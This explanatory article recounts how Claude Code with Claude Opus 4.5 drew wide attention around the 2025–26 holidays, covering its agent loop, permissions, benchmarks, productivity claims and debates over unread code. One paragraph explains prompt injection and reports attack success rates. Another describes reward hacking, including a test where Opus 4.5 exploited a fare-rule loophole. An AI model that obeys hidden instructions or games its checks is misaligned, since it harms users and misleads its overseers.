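# How Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 went viral in January 2026

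## Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.5 before the holidays

Claude Code is a programming tool from the American AI company Anthropic. Over the December 2025 holidays and through January 2026, many programmers and a fair number of people who had never written code tried it with a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and posted about the results. Many reported very large gains, and some called the pairing artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has several competing definitions but broadly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

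Anthropic opened Claude Code to the public in February 2025 and released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, some weeks before the excitement began. Several of the features that newcomers marvelled at in January 2026 had been available since the spring of 2025.

### The agent loop

When a user asks an ordinary chatbot about a fault in a program, it returns text. The user then has to paste the text into the right file, run the program, and report any error. An agent is a model that does those steps itself, working towards a goal in a loop by using tools and reading the results. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a documentation page for developers, describes a cycle in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results, and repeats until the task is complete.

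Suppose a user types that an online shop charges the wrong total whenever a customer enters a discount code. The model hasn't seen the shop's code, so it first requests a search of the project for the word "discount". The software around the model runs the search and returns a list of files. The model opens the two most likely files, finds a function that subtracts the discount after adding tax, swaps the order, and runs the project's tests. One test fails with an error message showing that the receipt no longer adds up, because the code that prints receipts was written for the old order. The model edits that file too and runs the tests again. They pass, and the model reports its changes to the user, who has typed only one sentence.

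Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes almost the same sequence for the request "fix the failing tests". Anthropic sorts the steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result, though these overlap in practice. A question about the code may only require gathering context, and a large reorganisation of a program may involve mostly verification. The user can interrupt at any time.

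The model doesn't have to be right the first time, because a mistake usually produces an error message when the tests run, and the loop feeds that message back to the model. Gergely Orosz (2025), in *How Claude Code is built*, an issue of his newsletter for software engineers, found the tool especially helpful on jobs where it could run the program and check the output. The loop helps less when nothing fails visibly, such as when a program runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

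### The harness

Claude Code is a harness, the programmers' term for the software around a model. Gergely Orosz, who interviewed its makers, described it as a lightweight shell over a model that does almost all the work. Jared Zoneraich analyzed the tool independently of Anthropic for a conference workshop, and his *How Claude Code Works* (2025) describes a similar design. The control loop is simple, and the engineering lies in the tools, the permissions and the handling of the model's limited memory.

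Claude Code first ran in a terminal, a text window where a user types commands, and it can run any command there that the user can. It can also read every file in the project folder. Earlier coding assistants mostly worked from the one file open on the screen, whereas Claude Code can trace a fault through a dozen files and change them together. These abilities also apply outside programming. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who explained the tool to lay readers in his newsletter One Useful Thing, pointed out that Word and PowerPoint files are code underneath, so an agent that writes code can make those too.

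An agent that can act on a user's computer can also do damage. Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, and his team considered running it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that would contain its mistakes, but chose to run it directly on the user's machine because that was simpler. Instead, they had the agent ask permission before editing a file or running a command. Gergely Orosz called the permissions system the most complex part of the product. Users can approve trusted commands in advance, let the agent edit files freely, or restrict it to proposing a plan. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before changing it so the user can undo its edits, but Anthropic warns that it makes no such copy of a remote database or a live website. Mollick advised amateurs to make backups, use a dedicated folder and keep the agent away from anything they couldn't risk losing.

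Permissions also matter because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported the figures from Anthropic's published chart of test results for Opus 4.5. A single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. An attacker who could try ten different attacks succeeded 33.6% of the time, and one who could try a hundred succeeded 63.0% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse, at 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0%. Willison acknowledged the improvement but concluded that people building on these models should assume a determined attacker will succeed.

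The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. For Opus 4.5 it was 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or roughly 150,000 English words. The window has to hold the whole conversation, every file the agent has opened and the output of every command, so a long job fills it. Claude Code then compacts the session by summarising the work so far, emptying the window and continuing from the summary. Cherny said in *Claude Code*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast, that the team had tried more sophisticated methods, such as rewriting old tool results or cutting old messages, before settling on asking Claude to summarise. Compaction is a large part of why the agent can run for hours, but it also loses information, and instructions from early in a session are among the most likely to be lost.

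CLAUDE.md is a plain text file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of every session. A programmer might write down which commands run the tests, or which folder not to touch. The team had looked at elaborate designs for machine memory before shipping what Cherny described as a file that has some stuff in it.

Long instructions for particular jobs would soon leave little room in the context window for the work itself if the agent loaded them all at the start. Skills avoid this problem. A skill is a folder of instructions and tools for a particular kind of task, such as building a spreadsheet. The agent starts with only a short description of the skill and loads the rest when a task calls for it. Subagents also save space. The main agent gives part of a job to a second instance of a model, which has its own context window. That instance might read forty files and return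 a paragraph, so the files never enter the main agent's window. Subagents can also work in parallel, and easier jobs can go to cheaper models.

Claude Code connects to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a company make its product available to any agent. Mollick's examples included publishers who gave agents access to scientific papers and payment firms who let them analyse financial data. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point, such as formatting the code after each edit or running the tests whenever the agent stops. Users can put the same instruction in CLAUDE.md, but the model may overlook it, whereas a hook runs regardless. Users could write and share all of these extensions, and by January they were actively doing so.

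### From a music question to a billion dollars

Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 after five years at Meta. Nobody had asked him to build a coding product. He told Casey Newton in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that he wanted to learn how Anthropic's API worked, and that he built a small program in the terminal so he wouldn't have to design a visual interface. The account is Cherny's own, and Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. One day Cherny asked the program what music he was listening to. It queried the music player by writing a few lines of AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac applications. Cherny didn't know AppleScript. He posted the result to colleagues and got two reactions.

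The prototype "couldn't code yet", Boris Cherny recalled in an interview transcript from Versolexis, *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*. It could code once he gave it access to the terminal and files, after talking with Cat Wu, a colleague who was studying how agents use computers and later became the product's manager. The team released a version inside Anthropic in November 2024. About 20% of the engineering staff used it on the first day and half by the fifth. The company then argued over whether to sell it or keep it as a private advantage.

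Press accounts date Claude Code's launch to either February or May 2025. Anthropic announced it as a limited research preview on 24 February, together with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic said the tool could search a code base, edit files, write and run tests, and submit the results. The company also reported that in early testing the tool had finished in one pass some tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more. General release came on 22 May with Anthropic's *Claude 4* announcement, and Willison recorded the same date in his notes from the launch event. Anthropic later counted Claude Code's first six months from May.

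Claude Code was then one of many AI coding products. The hosts of Latent Space divided the market into editors with built-in AI (Cursor was the best known), "teammate" agents that took a task and returned finished work, agents in the terminal, and platforms for vibe coding. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in February 2025 to mean making software by describing it in ordinary language and accepting the generated code with little or no reading. People soon used the term for any programming with AI, but Anthropic's own engineers weren't vibe coding in the original sense. Cherny guessed in the spring that Claude Code had written about 80% of its own code, and Wu added that people reviewed a lot of it.

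The tool was expensive. Wu put the average at about $6 a day for each active user, when Cursor cost $20 a month, and some Anthropic engineers had run up more than $1,000 in a single day. Still, usage grew more than tenfold in the three months after the May release, and by September the product was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of over $500 million. Anthropic reported that this rate reached $1 billion in November and named Netflix, Spotify, KPMG and Salesforce among the users. Willison explained in *Anthropic acquires Bun* that such a figure, called a run rate, is the current month's revenue multiplied by 12. He also noted that Anthropic's total run rate had been $7 billion in October, so Claude Code accounted for about a seventh of the company's revenue.

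Gergely Orosz also reported an early productivity figure from Anthropic. Engineers there submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they are merged. Pull request throughput rose 67% while the engineering staff doubled, although one would normally expect new hires to lower the average. The figure is decent evidence that the staff really used Claude Code. But it is Anthropic's measurement of its own product and has no comparison group, and a tool that makes small changes easier will raise the number of changes whether or not the software improves.

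### Why the models improved during 2025

The model changed more over the year than the harness around it. In a December 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Cherny recalled that a year earlier Claude had struggled to write terminal commands without punctuation errors and could work for only seconds or minutes at a time. He also reported 259 merged pull requests in thirty days.

Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, credits reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a training method that OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 working on. "Verifiable" means that a program can check the answer. In outline, the trainers give the model a piece of software with a known fault, and the model tries many times to repair it, using the same sort of tools it will have in the harness. After each attempt, the trainers' software runs tests that detect the fault,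 and it adjusts the model to make sequences of actions that led to a pass more likely. No person has to read the code, so the trainers can run an enormous number of attempts. Because the reward covers the whole sequence, the model practices reading errors and trying again as well as writing code.

Small gains in reliability can greatly increase how often an agent finishes a long job. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and one bad step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 0.98⁵⁰ of such jobs, or about 36%. At 99.5% per step, it finishes about 78%. Real agents finish more than this because they recover from many of their errors, but the example shows how a modest improvement in the model can feel to a user like a qualitative change. Willison described coding agents as going from "often-work to mostly-work" in November 2025.

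A model trained this way may also learn to satisfy the check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic claimed in May that its Claude 4 models took such shortcuts 65% less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks prone to them. Reward hacking can be hard to tell apart from legitimate problem solving. In one test, Opus 4.5 played an airline agent who was expected to refuse a customer's request to change a cheap ticket that allowed no changes. The model found that the rules did allow an upgrade to a better cabin, where tickets could be changed. The test marked this as a failure. Anthropic presented it as creative problem solving, but conceded that in other settings the same behaviour could count as reward hacking.

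### The release of Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and called it the best model in the world for coding and agents. The main evidence was a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified (Kanchwala, 2025, *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*). Claude Opus 4 had scored 72.5% in May, and no model had passed 80% before, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.5 Sets New Bar for Coding AI*. The test consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, the model receives the code and the original problem report, and has to produce a change that passes tests it hasn't seen.

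The table also draws on OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), published seventeen days later, and takes the Gemini score from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. Most of the prices come from Willison's post on the day of the release.

| Model | Company | SWE-bench Verified | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 80.9% | $5 / $25 |
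| GPT-5.2 Thinking | OpenAI | 80.0% | $1.75 / $14 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 77.9% | $1.25 / $10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 77.2% | $3 / $15 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | OpenAI | 76.3% | $1.25 / $10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 76.2% | $2 / $12 |

The gap between first and second place is four or five problems out of 500, and each company chose the settings for its own model. The test also makes all the models look more capable than they are. GPT-5.2 scored 80.0% on it but only 55.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder, related test that covers four programming languages and is designed more carefully to avoid problems that may have been in the models' training data.

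Price probably mattered more to ordinary users than the score did. Anthropic had cut the price of Opus by two thirds, from $15 and $75 per million input and output tokens. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* also reported that at medium effort the model matched the best score of the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 with 76% fewer output tokens. On those figures, a task that used $15 of output with Sonnet would use about $6 with Opus. Anthropic also removed the Opus-specific limits for subscribers. On its more expensive plans, it raised the overall limits so that people had about as many Opus tokens as they'd previously had Sonnet tokens, and someone with time off at Christmas could use the company's best model all day. The same release added Claude Code to Anthropic's desktop app, where users could run several sessions at once, and made its planning mode ask clarifying questions before starting work.

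Opus 4.5 got a lot of attention for scoring higher than any human candidate ever had on a difficult two-hour exam that Anthropic gives applicants for a performance-engineering job. But according to a footnote, the model made several attempts in parallel and a selection method chose among them. Without a time limit, working inside Claude Code, it matched the best human. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* reported the caveat at the time. Anthropic gave no score for a single attempt within two hours, which is what a human applicant gets. It noted that the exam doesn't test collaboration, communication or the instincts that develop over years.

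Outside testers placed Claude Opus 4.5 near the top but not clearly ahead. It scored 70 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, level with GPT-5.1 and behind Gemini 3 Pro's 73, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It came first, with 44%, on a set of hard tasks in the terminal, the sort of work Claude Code does.

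Willison's own trial fits less well with the story of a sudden leap. He had early access over a weekend and used the model in Claude Code on sqlite-utils, a database tool he maintains. In two days it did most of the work on 20 sets of changes across 39 files, which added 2,022 lines and removed 1,173. When his access ran out with a few jobs left, he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and, by his account, kept working at the same pace. He concluded that his work had failed to show a difference between the models, not that the new one was no better, and he asked AI companies to publish prompts that the old model failed and the new one passed. By May 2026 he was calling November an inflection point and conceding that this had taken a while to become clear. Perhaps he missed something on the first weekend, or perhaps the older model was already good enough for much of what people would praise in January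 and the change over the holidays was in how many people tried it, or both.

### The rivals in December

Willison counted five models that were informally considered the best in quick succession that autumn: Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5. The three companies that made them each had a coding agent to go with their models.

Google released Gemini 3 and its agent platform, Antigravity, on 18 November (Smith, 2025, *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained*). Antigravity looked more like a conventional code editor than Claude Code did, and it had a second screen for assigning agents to plan, carry out and check tasks in the editor, terminal and browser. Google described it as a public preview in *The latest AI news we announced in November*.

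OpenAI's agent, Codex, was the closest match to Claude Code and its main competitor. OpenAI also uses the name for a family of models. It announced GPT-5.2 on 11 December, though commentators looking back often list it among the November models. The announcement came ten days after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" over Gemini 3. On 18 December OpenAI followed with GPT‑5.2‑Codex, a version tuned for the agent, with better compaction for long sessions and stronger results on large changes to existing code (*Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex*, 2025). Anyone comparing tools over Christmas therefore had a week-old Codex model and a month-old Opus model. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied at 62 on Artificial Analysis's coding index that month, and Opus 4.5 had 60, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*.

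## How enthusiasm spread over the holiday break

Some people, mostly those whose job was to try new models, were making very strong claims for Opus 4.5 weeks before Christmas. One was Dan Shipper, who runs Every, a subscription service that publishes and teaches about AI. After the release, he built a reading app in one week between meetings and estimated that it would have taken him six months before, according to Parrott's article in Every's own newsletter, *How Every Is Harnessing the World-changing Shift of Opus 4.5*.

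Other users liked the model but kept hitting their usage limits. In *Holiday update*, a blog post of 23 December, Averpil (2025) preferred Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to Gemini 3 Pro for most programming. But on the $20-a-month plan, he hit his limits much faster with Opus and sometimes had to fall back on Gemini.

Two days later Anthropic doubled the limits on how much Claude subscribers could use in each five-hour period and each week. The increase ran from 25 to 31 December and covered individuals on the Pro and Max plans, including anyone who signed up that week, according to Anthropic's *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025). Anthropic also reset the weekly count at the start, so subscribers who had already used up their allowance could begin again with double. Team and Enterprise accounts were not included. The company later explained that many business customers were less active over the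 holiday and had left computing power unused, according to Techzine's *Claude developers concerned about usage limits*. OpenAI also doubled its Codex limits until 1 January, as Geo News' *AI coding assistant Codex and Claude's usage limits increased amid Christmas holiday* reported.

### Karpathy's post and Cherny's reply

On 26 December Andrej Karpathy wrote on X that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He sensed that he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined what had become available over the past year, and that failing to do so was a "skill issue". He listed what a programmer now had to master, including subagents, skills, hooks and MCP. He wrote that it was as if someone had handed out a powerful alien tool with no manual while an earthquake rocked the profession.

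Karpathy had been a prominent doubter only ten weeks earlier. In a podcast interview published on 17 October, he had said that the models were "not there", that the industry was pretending otherwise, and that for now he mostly wanted autocomplete. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a forum post of 27 December, compared the two statements and treated the change as a big update. But the tenfold figure was Karpathy's guess at what a skilled user could get, and he was complaining that he wasn't getting it. He also didn't name Opus 4.5 or Claude Code. The forum writer made that connection and labelled it a guess.

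Other programmers responded with their own versions of Karpathy's remark about being behind. In *Back to the starting line*, Manrubia (2025) asked who Karpathy could be behind, since everyone was now back at the start.

Cherny replied that he felt this way most weeks, and described tracking down a memory leak, a fault that makes a program hold on to memory it no longer needs. He had started the traditional way, connecting a diagnostic tool and searching by hand through what the program had stored. A colleague working on the same fault asked Claude to take a snapshot of the memory and look for objects that shouldn't still be there. Claude found the cause and submitted a fix at the first attempt. Cherny thought new graduates were sometimes the best users, because they had no memories of what older models couldn't do. He also wrote that, for the first time in his career, he had just gone a month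 without opening an IDE, the editor in which programmers normally write code, and that Opus 4.5 had written around 200 pull requests for him.

### What 259 pull requests amount to

Cherny reported on 27 December, in a post that Willison (2025) copied to his blog, that the 259 pull requests he had landed in thirty days contained 497 commits (saved steps in a code base's history). They added 40,000 lines, all written by Claude Code with Opus 4.5, and removed 38,000.

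That is about nine pull requests a day, weekends included, with roughly two commits in each. The average pull request added 154 lines and removed 147. The thirty days began around 27 November, three days after Anthropic released the model, so almost all of this work came before Christmas. Cherny's figures are evidence of what the model could do in an ordinary working month, at least for him.

The lines added and removed nearly cancel out, leaving a net gain of about 2,000 lines, or eight per pull request. Cherny may have spent the month improving existing code, which good programmers often do by deleting as much as they add, or Claude may have written a lot of code that it soon had to replace. Moving a function between files also counts as lines removed and added, even if the program works as before. The totals don't show which of these happened.

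The averages may also be misleading, because a few very large changes can raise the average to 154 lines even if most pull requests are tiny. The forum writer, citing another Anthropic employee, warned that many might be bug fixes of a few lines. Cherny had recently asked users for feedback and closed 19 pull requests the next morning, which suggests that those were small fixes.

A count of merged pull requests measures how often people finish work and get it accepted, but not how hard the work was, whether anybody needed it, how many bugs it introduced, or how long colleagues spent reviewing it. Anthropic offers business customers the same kind of count. Its *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* covers merged pull requests and committed lines, with and without Claude Code's help. The company has conceded that pull requests alone are "an incomplete measure of developer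 velocity", as quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Internal Data* (2026).

Cherny also gave no figure for an earlier month, so readers can't calculate a speed-up from his post. He runs the product, has an obvious interest in promoting it, and knows how to use it better than almost anyone. Still, he was working on commercial software with many users, and he had stopped typing code altogether. In the spring he had said Claude wrote about 80% of the tool's code. The figures don't cover how much he still decided, specified and corrected.

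### From New Year to 7 January

Developers spent the last days of December posting what they had made. One of them, writing on the blog Thought Eddies (2025), was running two or three projects in parallel by the end of the holiday, mainly to avoid sitting idle while an agent worked. The developer found programming with agents "entrancing and addicting", far more than writing software by hand ever was. On 2 January Alex Lieberman, who had never taken a coding class, proposed an online community for Claude Code. More than 7,000 people signed up within a week, according to the 9 January podcast episode *Why Everyone Is Obsessed With Claude Code* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026).

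David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, wrote that he had done more personal coding projects over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years. He added that he could sense the limitations but knew nothing would be the same. The post got more than a million views, according to the podcast, and Elon Musk replied that "we've entered the singularity", a term for the point at which technology starts to advance faster than people can follow. Holz's comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because someone who runs a company may finish very few personal projects in ten years, and two free weeks with a good coding agent could easily beat that total. At about the same time, Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, posted that Claude Code had produced in an hour what her team had built over the previous year, and people shared her claim even more widely than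 most.

On 4 January Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 felt to him like an inflection point. He meant that a small improvement had suddenly made the models able to solve much harder programming problems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared the remark and agreed, which he might not have done if it had been about Opus alone.

Two days later, Orosz (2026) gave a more detailed account in *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?*. He had used the break to work on his newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, adding features he'd put off for months, including group subscriptions for larger companies and changes to the administration panel. He prompted the model, reviewed its code, checked that the old and new tests passed, and put a few hundred lines into production. While travelling, he reviewed and merged Claude's pull requests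 on his phone. Orosz acknowledged that the work was low-risk and that automated tests covered all the important logic. His trial was modest, but most of the holiday posts didn't describe code that had been both reviewed and used in a real product.

By 7 January the general press was covering Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic's "infinite vibe coding machine"* described it as "having a moment", and the podcast's host soon remarked that publications were writing stories without any particular news behind them. Also on 7 January, *What's going on with Claude Code usage limits?* (Fields, 2026) reported user complaints about tighter limits after the holiday offer ended.

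### The executives' multipliers

The most quoted speed-ups came from people who run companies. Malte Ubl, chief technology officer at Vercel, told the Wall Street Journal that he had finished in a week a complex project that would have taken him about a year without AI (Olson, *Claude Is Taking the AI World by Storm*, 17 January 2026). Vercel hosts websites and apps for people who use Claude Code and similar tools, so it benefits when they build more.

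Doing a year's work in a week is a speedup of about 50 times by the calendar. But Ubl was programming ten hours a day on his vacation, or 70 hours that week, and a working year has around 1,900 hours, so the speedup was about 27 times. That is still huge, but the year is his own estimate for a project he never did without AI. He was also comparing with having no AI at all, so the figure includes everything coding tools had gained since they first appeared, not just what Opus 4.5 added over the previous summer's models.

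Andrew Duca is chief executive of Awaken Tax, which makes tax software for cryptocurrency owners. He told Olson that Claude Code made him about five times as productive, and that he had dropped plans to hire more software engineers. The hiring decision is better evidence than the productivity estimate, because his company will suffer if he's wrong. But he didn't say how he arrived at the estimate, and he could still decide to hire later.

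Shipper told Axios that the tool could give one engineer the productivity of four or five. He also described his reading app as six months' work done in one week, which implies a factor of 26. Both claims can be true if the larger one describes a person building a new app alone and the smaller one describes an engineer's whole job. Shipper knows the tools well and praised Opus 4.5 before that was common, but he also sells subscriptions to people who want to keep up with AI.

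None of the three reported a measurement. Their figures can't be averaged into an estimate because each compares a different kind of work with a different imagined alternative.

### Watching a skill lose its value

Some of the same people were uneasy. Duca, who had been programming since middle school, called the experience amazing and scary. He said that he had spent his whole life developing the skill and that Claude Code had matched it on the first attempt. Olson found others who described awe, then sadness at seeing a program reproduce what had taken them a career to learn.

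In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, Orosz described his reaction as grief. He remembered how daunting his first real programming class had been and the years it took to get good. AI already wrote his code faster than he did, with similar results, and it did better than him in programming languages he knew less well. He felt that something valuable was suddenly being taken from him, and he wondered whether he would still enjoy the work.

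Their reactions are a little more persuasive than the multipliers, because Duca and Orosz were admitting that something they were proud of had lost value. But fear can also spread without good evidence. After days of reading about other people's gains and worrying about falling behind, a programmer who regularly used coding assistants thanked one sceptical poster for making them feel less crazy.

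### Why it happened in late December

Opus 4.5 had been out for more than a month before the excitement became widespread around New Year. In Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, Nathan Lambert agreed with the hype but found it odd that the jump seemed to have come weeks after the model's release. He suspected that a small change to the product had produced large gains, "real (or perceived)".

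The model clearly mattered. Shipper and Averpil were enthusiastic about it before the holiday, and most of the month Cherny described had passed by then. Ma (2025), writing on 28 December, had stopped thinking of his work as coding after using Opus 4.5 through OpenCode, a different harness, so people could have the same change of view without Claude Code. GPT-5.2 surprised Orosz as much as Opus did. None of this explains why the enthusiasm took a month to spread.

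An improved harness could explain the delay, but there is little evidence of a decisive change in December. Harnesses can make a large difference. Posit's *AI Newsletter 2026-01-16* (2026) noted that Opus 4.5 nearly doubled its accuracy on a benchmark called CORE-Bench when it ran in Claude Code instead of the benchmark's own harness. But testing Lambert's suspicion would require comparing Claude Code in November with Claude Code in late December. Ivers, in *December Awakening*, credited significant harness improvements in December but didn't identify any. The January changes that Zvi Mowshowitz listed in his newsletter post *Claude Codes* were mostly conveniences, such as loading a new skill without restarting the session.

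People's memories of the date don't help much either. The writer Paul Ford wrote, in an article that Willison excerpted, that Claude Code got much better in November. Karpathy later put the threshold in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, but he was talking about both Claude and Codex, and OpenAI had released two new models for programming that month.

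The doubled limits match the timing better, since they began the day before Karpathy's post. They must have helped people like Averpil, who already wanted more Opus than the $20 plan allowed. But OpenAI doubled its limits too, and Mowshowitz observed that the hype was almost entirely about Claude Code, not Codex. The enthusiasm also continued after the offer ended on 31 December. Some users then claimed that their allowance had shrunk by tens of percent, and Anthropic replied that it had only returned to normal. Even at normal limits, heavy users were getting a bargain. Thorsten Ball, who works on the competing agent Amp, wrote that $200 a month had never been the real price of the tokens they used. Figures for business accounts, which got no bonus, would be a good test of how much the extra capacity mattered.

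Social media amplified the enthusiasm. Holz's sentence about ten years reached a million views, and a post about saving forty minutes wouldn't have. Mowshowitz collected several complaints about this, including one that X had become a feed of beginners' exercises done at record speed. He also quoted a developer who felt he was outproducing companies with more than a thousand programmers, using nine of Anthropic's top subscriptions and four of OpenAI's. People with unremarkable results had little reason to post, so anyone who judged the tool from their feed would have overestimated the typical gain. But striking claims spread on X all year, so social media alone can't explain the timing.

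Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown University, told Axios she thought the holiday itself was the real catalyst. The models had improved noticeably but not hugely, she said, and the break gave people time to set up Claude Code and experiment. In *Entries for January 3, 2026* (2026), a programmer similarly argued that most programmers have jobs and can't immerse themselves in a side project in early December. He said this was the first long holiday on which he had felt able to go all out with agents. Looking back in May, Fowler (2026) also thought, in *November Inflection*, that the break had reinforced a change that began with the November models.

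Free time over the holiday is the best explanation for the delay. Early converts such as Shipper and Cherny used these tools as part of their jobs, and many later converts said they had finally had time to try them. Free time can't be the whole explanation, since programmers also had Christmas off in 2024, when Claude Code wasn't yet on sale. The enthusiasm also depended on a model good enough to impress people within a few days.

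The holiday also led people to start new, personal projects, since they had no employer's code base to worry about. Lambert noted that the models were far easier to use on projects started from scratch than on production software with strict standards. Axios similarly warned its readers about the gap between a working prototype and a secure product that a company can maintain. Willison's holiday projects included a version of the JavaScript programming language written in Python. He had the agent write it and did not read the code. It worked well enough to run in a browser, but by May he was describing it as buggy, slow and insecure, and he had quietly retired quite a few of his other holiday projects.

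## Peter Steinberger's essay and the debate over unread code

Willison treated his unread JavaScript project as a holiday experiment. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had earlier founded a PDF software company, already routinely released software that way. He described the practice in a late December 2025 blog essay called "Shipping at Inference-Speed" (inference means running a trained model). Steinberger argued that the model's speed and hard thinking now limited how much software he could make. He added that most software needs little hard thinking, because most apps take in data, change its form, perhaps store it, and show it to the user.

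"I don't read much code anymore," Steinberger wrote. Addy Osmani (2026) quoted the passage a few days later in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*. Steinberger watched the code scroll past as the agent wrote it and sometimes looked at the key parts. He still knew where the components were and how the system fitted together, and he thought that was usually enough. By December he expected a prompt to produce code that worked at the first attempt, which had amazed him in May.

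### How he worked

Steinberger began every project with a command-line program (one that runs in the terminal) so that the agent could test it without his help. For a browser extension to summarise YouTube videos, he first built a command-line tool that turned videos and documents into text and passed the text to a model. Once that worked, he built the whole extension in a day.

Steinberger chose programming languages partly by how well agents wrote them. He used TypeScript for websites and Swift for Mac software. For command-line programs he had settled on Go, which he hadn't considered a few months earlier, because agents wrote it well and its simple type system let automatic checks run quickly. He spent more time choosing outside libraries, which he wanted to be well maintained and popular enough that the model's training data would cover them.

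He usually worked on three to eight projects at once, one large and the rest small. Switching between them was so tiring that he could only do it at home, in silence. He added new ideas to Codex's queue of instructions. He rarely had a complete picture of what he wanted, so he built something, played with it and changed it. He was usually the bottleneck, so he saw little use for systems that coordinate many agents. His being the bottleneck seems slightly at odds with the essay's title, though deciding what to change probably counts as hard thinking.

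Steinberger committed his changes straight to the main branch, the current version of a project's code, instead of opening a pull request. He almost never went back to an earlier version. If he disliked a result, he asked the model to change it. He kept a folder of documentation about each project's parts and used a script and standing instructions to make the agent read the relevant files before it started. His prompts had become short, and a screenshot with the words "fix padding" was often enough.

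In *The creator of Clawd* (2026), a podcast episode of 28 January, Gergely Orosz credited Steinberger with more than 6,600 commits that month. That is about 236 a day, or 14 times Cherny's rate in December. The comparison favors Steinberger, because someone who works alone and commits every small change to the main branch accumulates commits much faster than someone whose colleagues review each change. His main project by then was a personal assistant, later called OpenClaw.

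Commenters on Hacker News, in a thread that frontpage reproduces, asked what all this activity had produced. One estimated that Steinberger had spent $51,000 on tokens in three months and asked whether he had built anything except tools for using more tokens. Another pointed out that programmers were already making impressive prototypes in a day fifteen years ago, and that polished apps still took years. Someone replied that the small tools were parts of the much larger assistant. Another developer, who had spent about $1,500 and two months on a compiler, thought it would have taken a year without AI. The sceptics had the stronger case in December, since the assistant was unfinished and nobody had measured anything.

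### Why he credited Codex

The essay appeared during the excitement about Claude Code, but Steinberger credited OpenAI. The real change for him came with GPT-5 in Codex, a few weeks after its release, and he called the later step to GPT-5.2 massive.

His main example was VibeTunnel, a program for controlling a terminal from a web browser. Steinberger recounted in *VibeTunnel* that he, Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher built the first version in about 24 hours with Claude Code. He then worked on it for two months. He wanted to move a core part of it out of TypeScript and tried Rust, Go and Zig, a language for fast, low-level programs, but the models of the time failed at all three. In December he gave Codex a two-sentence prompt to convert the whole forwarding system to Zig. Codex ran for more than five hours, compacted its context several times, and produced a working conversion without further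 help.

A conversion suits an agent unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. Steinberger used "working" to mean that the program ran, and he gave no test results or assessment of the Zig code. He also didn't report trying the same conversion with Opus 4.5. His example is good evidence that models had improved since the summer, but it doesn't show that Codex was ahead of Claude.

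Steinberger compared Codex and Opus from daily use. Codex sometimes read files in silence for ten or fifteen minutes before writing anything, which annoyed him but made it much more likely to fix the right thing. He found Opus eager and great for small edits, but on large features and reorganisations it often didn't read a whole file or missed parts. Codex could take four times as long on a task, but he often still finished sooner because he didn't have to go back and correct its fixes. He also liked that GPT-5.2's training data ran to the end of August, while Opus's stopped in mid-March.

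Part of this contrast concerned older models. While Steinberger wrote the essay, Codex was cleaning up code that Opus 4.0 had left behind, and the repeated repairs he described dated from when he still used Claude Code. He still used Opus for most automation on his computer, ran his assistant on it, and thought the assistant would be less than half as much fun on GPT-5.

Onur Solmaz, another heavy user, independently formed a similar impression that December. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning level seemed to him much more careful at designing and debugging complex systems, though it took about five times as long, while Opus 4.5 seemed better at designing interfaces. Solmaz suspected that most people preferred Opus because they lacked the patience or the $200 subscription. Ronacher disagreed. Steinberger had got him hooked on Claude early in the year and then moved to Codex, which Ronacher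 enjoyed much less. But in *A Year Of Vibes*, Ronacher (2025) admitted that he had "nothing beyond vibes" to support his preference.

### Noticing a bad design without reading it

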